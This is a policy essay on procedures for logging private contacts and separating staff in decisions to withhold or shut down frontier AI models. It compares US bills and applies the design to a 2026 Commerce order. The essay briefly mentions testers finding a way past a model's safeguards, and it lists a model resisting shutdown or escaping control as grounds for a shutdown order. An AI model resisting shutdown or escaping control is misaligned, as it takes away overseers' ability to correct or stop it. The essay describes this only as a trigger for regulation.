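Anthropic's reason deserves some weight, since helping every developer move faster could be dangerous. But the same reason would justify hiding almost anything important about how a company builds its models. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, which works rather like the index of withheld documents that courts require from agencies. Readers know that something is missing and roughly what it concerns, but they still have to trust METR about what it means.

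### How other fields protect people who must say no

Auditors, stock analysts, doctors who monitor drug trials and engineers who certify aircraft often work for or are paid by organisations that want a particular answer. After scandals, regulators restricted what those organisations may do to them.

| Field | Person who decides | What others may not do | Who enforces the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Outside auditor | Officers, directors and people they direct may not mislead, coerce or manipulate the auditor | The SEC |
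| Stock research | Analyst at an investment bank | Bankers may not approve research before publication, control the analyst's pay or retaliate over a report | FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, and the SEC |
| Drug trials | Independent monitoring board | The drug company generally may not see the results for each treatment while the trial is running | The FDA, mainly by giving a compromised trial less weight |
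| Airliner design | Manufacturer's employees who approve work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Supervisors may not harass or threaten them, or give them conflicting duties | The FAA |

After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress ordered a ban on pressuring auditors as part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the SEC wrote it into Rule 13b2-2. The SEC's examples of what could count as improper influence include offering an auditor a future job, supplying a false legal analysis and threatening to cancel other contracts. Pressure that fails still breaks the rule if the person applying it knew or should have known that it could have made the accounts materially misleading.

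The same act took the power to hire and pay the auditor away from managers and gave it to a committee of independent directors. That probably matters at least as much as the ban, because a finance director who cannot dismiss the auditor has less to threaten her with. John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies in 2014 and found signs that financial reporting had improved after the act, but they could not tell from the research how much of the improvement the act had caused. Only the SEC can bring a civil case under Rule 13b2-2, and it usually learns of pressure on an auditor after the accounts have turned out to be false.

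In the late 1990s, investment banks wanted business from the companies their analysts covered, so analysts publicly praised companies that they mocked in private emails. In 2003, ten firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle the resulting cases. They also had to have a lawyer or compliance officer present when bankers and analysts discussed certain subjects. The rules in the table, now in FINRA Rule 2241, apply across the industry.

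Ohad Kadan and colleagues (2009) found that after the reforms, analysts whose firms did business with a company were no longer more likely than others to recommend its shares, but they were still reluctant to tell investors to sell. Some firms still broke the rules. In 2014 FINRA fined ten firms a total of $43.5 million for using their analysts to compete for a role in a planned share sale by the retailer Toys "R" Us.

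The boards that monitor large drug trials see which patients are doing better while the trial is still running, and can recommend stopping it. Their members are usually doctors and statisticians from outside the company. FDA guidance from 2006 advises them to discuss those results in sessions closed to the company and to keep separate minutes. Because the company does not know the results, it has little to argue with the board about. Federal rules require such a board only for some emergency research on patients who cannot consent, but most large trials of treatments for serious disease have one.

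The system worked well in March 2021, when AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79% effective in an American trial. Within a day, the monitoring board told the company and the government health institute supporting the trial that the announcement seemed to rest on outdated figures. The institute made the concern public, and two days later AstraZeneca revised the figure to 76%. The correction was small and did not change the case for the vaccine, but it came quickly because the board could write to someone outside the company.

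However, secrecy is easily broken. In 2015 the drug company Orexigen published encouraging early results from a heart-safety trial of its weight-loss drug while the trial was still under way. The apparent benefit faded as more data arrived, and the trial ended early.

Engineers who certify aircraft are the closest match to staff on a company safety board. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees approve much of the work on a new aircraft on its behalf, so Boeing pays the people who check Boeing's compliance. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A House committee found that 39% of such employees who responded to a 2016 Boeing survey had perceived undue pressure. In December 2020 Congress made it unlawful for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with their work.

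An expert panel that Congress set up reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised these employees in a way that left fewer opportunities for interference. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and the ranking that determined who would be laid off first. In September 2025, nearly five years after Congress passed the ban, the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing. It alleged, among other things, that an employee had pressed a certifier to sign off on a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, even though the certifier had found that it did not comply. The case shows that the ban does not prevent all pressure, but also that someone now reports it.

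### A procedure for a company safety board

An AI developer could combine the better parts of these systems without waiting for Congress. Suppose Northgate, the imaginary developer, has a five-person safety board and must decide whether to release a model called N-6.

The contact log would cover anyone who contacts a board member, or the staff advising the board, about whether N-6 is safe enough to release, including Northgate's own executives, investors, suppliers, competitors and government officials. It would start on the day someone first proposes a launch date, to avoid a gap in the federal ban on private contacts, which doesn't cover calls made before a case opens. Questions about when the board will meet would be exempt.

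The board member would write the entry herself by the end of the next working day, and the other person could add corrections. The log would then include the decider's side of the conversation, which California's reporting rule left out. An entry might look like this:

> **Safety board contact log, model N-6, entry 31**
>
> On Tuesday 9 March 2027 Lena Hart, chief revenue officer, called board member Samuel Adeyemi for about ten minutes. She asked for a decision by Friday, saying that a competitor would launch on Monday and that two customers would sign contracts worth $40 million if N-6 came out this month. She also said that the 14 successful break-ins in the network test came from a faulty machine. Mr Adeyemi told her that he could not discuss timing and asked for evidence about the machine. Ms Hart's server records, added on 10 March, are filed as item 58. In a reply added on 11 March,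 the test team said that the machine was faulty in three of the 14 runs and that the other 11 results stand.

The entry separates a commercial argument, which the board should ignore, from a factual one that proved partly correct. Without the log, Adeyemi might have gone into the meeting believing the whole test was worthless, and the testers would not have known why.

Anyone submitting evidence or arguments to the board would put them in a single file that all five members and the test team can read. The board could not rely on anything outside that file. Hart could still argue for release, but the testers would be able to read her argument and answer it. A warning from a competitor or a request from the White House would go into the same file.

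**Written reasons and dissents.** The board would record which tests it relied on, what risks it accepted and how each member voted. A member who disagreed could attach a page explaining why. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue frontier training runs, and that documentation would supply much of the material for the record. The signed decision would go into a register open to every director. If someone told the directors that the board had approved three features when it had approved one, they could check the register and find the error.

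**A copy outside the company.** Because Northgate might alter or lose its own log, it could send an outside body a hash of the file every evening. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and changing a single letter of the document changes the code. The outside body would learn nothing about N-6, but could later check whether the log had changed since March. Within a week of the decision, Northgate would also deposit an encrypted copy of the full file.

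OpenAI could lodge its copy of the file with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who already supervise its commitments. Another developer might use an independent trustee, who would open the file if a court ordered it or a regulator with authority over the company requested it. A hash cannot reveal a conversation that nobody logged, so the risk of a contradictory email surfacing later, as at PG&E, would have to deter people from keeping conversations off the record.

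The people who run the system also need protection. Boeing's experience suggests that product managers should not set the pay of the safety board's staff or decide which of them to lay off. At Northgate, the independent directors would make those decisions, and would have to give written reasons before removing a member of the safety board. If Northgate put the whole procedure into the framework it publishes under SB 53, California's attorney general could enforce it.

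### Speed, privilege, secrets and candour

Executives will object that this paperwork takes too long, and they are right about withdrawing or shutting down a model. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and nobody should have to fill in a log before giving one. Delaying a release by a day to complete the file costs the company some revenue, but a released model may do harm before anyone can recall it. Northgate could therefore let its board restrict a model at once and write its reasons the next day, while requiring a complete file before any release.

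Company lawyers will worry about privilege, the rule that protects confidential legal advice from disclosure in court. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that privilege covers employees' communications with company lawyers but not the underlying facts. Most federal appeals courts have ruled that a company that voluntarily shows privileged papers to the government can no longer use privilege to withhold them from others. Legal advice should therefore be kept in a separate folder that the outside body does not receive. The test results and Hart's call are not legal advice, even if a lawyer is given a copy.

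A written dissent could still hurt Northgate in a lawsuit if N-6 later caused damage. Delaware law, under which OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated, gives directors a reason to accept that risk. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's supreme court let shareholders sue the directors of an ice cream maker after a deadly listeria outbreak, partly because the minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety. Boeing's directors faced a similar claim over the 737 MAX, and the case settled for $237.5 million. A record of a warning could be the directors' best defence if it shows that they answered the warning, but it would be the strongest evidence against them if it shows that they ignored it.

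The log would also be valuable to spies and hackers, since it would collect a model's worst weaknesses in one place. Northgate can reduce this danger by describing weaknesses in general terms in the log and keeping working instructions for exploiting them in a restricted annex. The outside body does not need the annex unless a dispute depends on it.

The hardest objection to answer is that people speak less freely when someone is writing down what they say. Some evidence comes from the Federal Reserve, whose interest-rate committee agreed in 1993 to publish transcripts of its meetings after five years. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) compared the language of the meetings before and after this change. Members prepared more thoroughly once they knew that outsiders would read their words, but less experienced members also became more inclined to conform. The researchers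 thought the better preparation mattered more. A board deciding on an AI model differs from a committee setting interest rates, and its members might be more afraid of lawsuits than of looking foolish.

Northgate could limit the damage by recording the board's reasons and votes but not a transcript of its discussion. It would also need to leave some names out of its log of contacts, because SB 53 requires large developers to let staff who work on critical safety risks report dangers anonymously. If an engineer reports through that channel that N-6 is dangerous, the log should omit her name, but it should still name an executive who calls to say that she is exaggerating.

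## What a law for model-release decisions would need

Northgate could adopt that procedure by itself, but only Congress can impose one on the Commerce Department and the White House. Members of the House introduced two relevant bills in July 2026, and in October the press published a third text, which Anthropic had been circulating privately. All three would give developers more protection than Anthropic had in June, but neither July bill would require anyone to record a private warning like the one from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

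### The proposals in Congress

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and hire outside auditors, and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July and had taken no further action by September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that month that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

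The other bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require the largest developers to be able to shut their models down, and would let the government order a shutdown after a serious incident. Both bills will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first.

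*Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says that Politico obtained Anthropic's confidential draft of an AI safety bill. The company's head of federal affairs said the draft had gone to "a small number of congressional offices", as quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This is lawful lobbying, and Anthropic would not have had to include the text in its quarterly lobbying report. The company promised revisions after safety advocates objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

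| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary | The Homeland Security Secretary, acting through CISA | A federal court, if Commerce asks it to |
| Grounds | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | An incident outside testing, such as a model resisting shutdown or unintended behaviour that kills ten people | Imminent risk on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control |
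| Developer's chance to respond | May request a hearing within 10 days; the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request | May ask for reconsideration within 48 hours; no answer after five days counts as a refusal | In court |
| Disclosure | Evidence to the developer, every order to Congress within 3 days, final orders to the public | A report to Congress, with no deadline | Commerce must present a detailed case to the court |
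| Court review | Final orders only, apart from constitutional claims | By the D.C. Circuit, if the developer petitions within 60 days | The court makes the decision itself |

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act quickly by issuing a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. He would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless he explained in writing why the danger was too urgent to wait. At the hearing, he would have to share all the information he had relied on and show that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, though he could renew it.

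These protections are useful, but a private call could still influence the decision. The bill provides for "an expedited hearing" without the words "on the record", so the APA's ban on private contacts and its separation of functions probably wouldn't apply. The Secretary could choose the hearing officer, and the bill doesn't bar him from choosing someone who helped build the case. If a competitor's call led to tests and the Secretary relied only on the results, he could leave the call out of what he gave the developer. The bill would also let anyone confidentially report a critical safety incident, which worried employees need but competitors could use too.

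The bill's most useful provision here makes its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. The provision might not have stopped the June order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would use the models, and the department could argue that this was a different reason. Anthropic could respond by citing White House adviser David Sacks's public statement about a usable cyber weapon.

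The Kill Switch Act would probably not have covered the June case, because its list of incidents does not include testers finding a way past a model's safeguards. The Act also lets the Secretary reject a developer's request for reconsideration by saying nothing, so the developer might go to court without knowing why it lost.

Anthropic's draft gives the decision to a judge, whom neither Commerce nor a competitor may lobby in private. But a competitor could still privately persuade Commerce to bring a case against one model and leave similar models alone. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would owe no deference to Commerce or the outside evaluators, and that evaluators could certify themselves. The court would also have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin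 of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

Two groups that usually disagree about regulation both want more disclosure. The Center for American Progress, on the left, wants mandatory disclosure and court review of every restriction on a model, whatever legal power officials use, and perhaps a way for Congress to override the restriction. The libertarian Cato Institute favours making officials publicly disclose their relevant communications, with protection for classified and private information. It suggested this while discussing jawboning, in which officials informally pressure companies over what they publish, and noted that Senators Ted Cruz and Ron Wyden had introduced the JAWBONE Act to address the problem. Cato was mainly concerned with what officials tell companies, but the same disclosure could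 cover what companies tell officials.

### Why clear standards and deadlines matter in court

A developer could challenge a licensing law under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text that people use models to write, but not the model's weights. Courts have not settled these questions.

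If the First Amendment does apply, having to get permission before releasing a model is a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it happens. Courts are very suspicious of prior restraints. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a ban on publishing AI research most strictly, allowing it only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They think licensing model releases would probably survive as an "administrative" prior restraint if it had adequate procedural safeguards.

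The Supreme Court set out such safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court held that the board could hold back a film only for a brief, fixed period before a judge ruled. The board itself had to go to court and prove its case, and the court had to decide promptly.

A later case applied similar reasoning to export controls on software. The government had told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him, partly because the export rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, allowed indefinite delay and provided no meaningful court review. The ruling covered only source code that people can read, and it is not binding, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and never issued a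 new decision. Still, the June order had much the same weaknesses as the export rules.

Anthropic's draft comes closest to the *Freedman* safeguards because the government must go to court first. The FRONTIER Act has a fairly clear standard that includes numbers, but it could keep a model off the market for 45 days before any judge considered the evidence. That delay is a weakness if releasing a model counts as speech. If it doesn't, Congress has more freedom, but a law that met the stricter test would be safe either way.

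Clear standards also make hidden influence easier to detect. An official who may block a model for any reason connected with national security can do so because of a competitor's argument and never mention that argument in her explanation. If the law instead requires her to find a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, she has to show evidence of that risk, and outsiders can ask whether similar models present it too.

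### A combined design

Congress could take the FRONTIER Act's emergency power and add the protections it lacks. The table shows the main additions.

| Part | What the law would require | Gap it would close |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | One procedure for every order or request that limits a particular model | Export-control orders are exempt from the APA, and informal requests have no procedure at all |
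| Contact log | The caller and the official each file an account by the end of the next working day | The federal ban starts only when a hearing is coming; the FCC and California rules relied mainly on companies to report |
| Naming the source | Anyone who passes on an outsider's message, including White House staff, says whose it was | A company can hide behind a presidential adviser |
| Public index | An entry for every contact and document, with redacted and classified versions where necessary | Commerce's letters are confidential, and information requests take months |
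| Separated staff | Testers give evidence openly, and an officer from another agency hears the case | Investigators can advise the deciding official in private |
| Consequence for breach | A hidden contact leads to a new review and daily fines | Courts rarely undo a decision, and penalties are small |

To cover orders on model releases, Congress would have to lift the export-control exemption for them and require a decision "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing". It would also have to override the APA's exceptions for tests, military functions, initial licences and matters that a court will later try afresh. The law would cover officials' informal requests that a company delay, limit or withdraw a model, such as the one they made to OpenAI about GPT-5.6, but not ordinary technical advice.

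The contact log would start with the first warning about a model, even if no official had yet considered issuing an order. Both sides would report each contact, because each has reason to leave something out. If a company reports that it described a flaw in another company's model, and the official reports that the company also asked her to act before its own launch on Monday, the hearing officer can ask about the difference.

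White House staff would have to log outsiders' messages about a particular model and name the source of any they passed on. The law would not stop the President from supervising the Commerce Secretary. It would probably have to leave out the President's own conversations, since it is doubtful that Congress has the power to regulate them. This exception would leave a gap, but a smaller one than exempting the whole White House would.

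The FRONTIER Act would partly separate staff. A new Under Secretary would license the outside evaluators and receive incident reports, while the Secretary would keep the power to issue emergency orders (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). But the Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary and would have to consult that official about each order. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests that CAISI supply testing methods while other officials handle licensing and enforcement. A law could add a rotating list of administrative law judges from other agencies to hear challenges. The Secretary could overrule a judge's decision, as recent Supreme Court rulings on presidential control probably require, but would have to sign and publish his reasons.

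If an official hid a contact, a different hearing officer would review the order within seven days. Cancelling the order automatically would put a possibly dangerous model back on sale, and a developer's friend could trigger that on purpose. The new officer would disregard anything the caller had claimed unless someone had tested it, and the order would stand only if the remaining evidence supported it. The official who hid the contact would leave the case. The caller's company would pay a fine for every day its account was late, perhaps up to $1 million, the daily maximum in the FRONTIER Act for most other violations. By comparison, California fined Edison only $50,000 for its unreported meeting in Warsaw.

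### The June order under this design

Suppose this law had been in force on Thursday 11 June 2026, when Jassy told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the way past Fable 5's safeguards. The time limits in the table are illustrative and run from the date of the order.

| Date | What happens | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June | Jassy warns White House staff and Bessent, who pass the warning to Commerce with his name | Commerce learns where the warning came from |
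| Friday 12 June | Everyone involved logs the calls; Lutnick issues a temporary order with a short statement of reasons | Anthropic learns who called, what they claimed and what danger officials see |
| Monday 15 June (3 days) | Commerce gives Anthropic the evidence or a cleared summary, sends the order to Congress and updates the public index | The public learns that the order exists and which companies called about Fable 5 |
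| Wednesday 17 June (5 days) | Commerce files a written record, including tests of comparable models | Anthropic sees everything except the classified parts; the public sees a redacted version |
| Monday 22 June (10 days) | An administrative law judge from another agency holds a hearing | Anthropic can question the testers and dispute the callers' claims |
| Wednesday 24 June (12 days) | The judge gives her decision | The public sees the result and a summary of the reasons |
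| Friday 26 June (14 days) | The order lapses unless the judge has upheld it | The public learns whether the model may return |

Under this procedure, Lutnick could still have issued the order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, when he did. Its protections apply after the order, and Anthropic could go to court at any point. The government began easing the controls on 26 June and lifted them on 30 June, so the procedure need not have taken longer than the private negotiations did.

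Anthropic already knew of the flaw from Amazon, so the log would mainly have added the other companies' claims, which are still secret. Anthropic would also have learned of the reported suspicion that a group linked to China had used the same method. If the source was classified, Anthropic might have received a cleared summary of when the suspected use took place and how confident officials were, without being told how they knew. It could then have searched its own records for that period.

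The file would also have made it possible to check the statement by Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export-control bureau, that the order rested on an evaluation and not on a phone call. Test results from before 11 June would support him. If the testers began work on Thursday night, the call at least prompted the evaluation, though the results might still justify the order.

Commerce would have had to explain by 17 June why it had acted only against Anthropic's two models, even though other companies' models could reportedly find the same software flaws. It might have had a good answer, since officials believed that no other model had reached Mythos's level. The judge could have accepted that answer and kept Fable 5 off the market until Anthropic finished its new filter. She could also have let the model return at once with temporary limits.

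The law would need to set a standard for withdrawing a model, as well as a procedure for doing so. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the June order because officials had used neither a formal testing process nor agreed thresholds. Without a threshold, the judge couldn't use even a complete log of calls to determine how dangerous a model had to be before Lutnick could withdraw it.

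The FRONTIER Act on its own would have improved matters less. Congress would have received the order by 15 June, but the public would not have seen any official explanation until Lutnick lifted the order on 30 June. The bill requires him to publish final orders and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders. He would also have had until at least early July to decide on a hearing that Anthropic requested in the first few days.

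### Objections to the design

**Delay.** Mark and Scher warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. A model that is helping someone attack a hospital must not stay available while officials complete paperwork, so the design lets them issue the order first and document it later. But 14 days may be too short to understand a complicated danger. The judge could allow one extension, though that would weaken the protection against arbitrary orders.

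Officials can redact working attack instructions from the public index, but an entry about a call on "a way past Fable 5's safeguards" would still tell attackers that such a method exists. Officials could hide the model's name until the developer had fixed the flaw, for up to 30 days. Hiding the name would be pointless once the government had withdrawn the model, because everyone would notice which model was gone. Redaction also would not help with classified evidence that officials cannot summarise without exposing a spy, and no fully adequate solution to that problem exists. A lawyer with security clearance could challenge such evidence on the developer's behalf, but she may miss a technical mistake if she can't discuss the evidence with the company's engineers.

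**Silence.** Some people will not report a danger if the developer will learn their names. The law should keep employees' names out of the log, as Northgate's procedure does. A large company needs secrecy less, and Amazon did take its finding to Anthropic. But a small security firm might depend on the developer for work. It could report confidentially to the testers, who would log the claim and withhold the firm's name from everyone except the judge, who could check whether the firm also worked for a competitor. Withholding names would not protect people whose warnings contain details that only one or two people could know, and a few of them will probably stay silent.

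**Flooding.** A rich company could overwhelm a small office with technical reports, especially now that AI models can write them cheaply. During the emergency review, the judge could limit each company to 20 pages plus test data and require Commerce to answer only points that might change the result. Even with that limit, a company with 50 experts will write a better 20 pages than a university researcher working alone. A publicly funded advocate, like the consumer office inside California's utilities commission, could reduce this advantage, but not eliminate it, by hiring experts to test the companies' claims.

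If official meetings leave a record, lobbyists will prefer dinners, private messaging apps and general conversations about competition with China. The law could require each deciding official to sign a list of her contacts before the judge rules, and make it a federal crime to knowingly leave one out. Inspectors could compare a random sample of these lists with calendars and phone records. These checks would catch careless people and deter some others, but they would miss two people who met in person, wrote nothing down and both lied.
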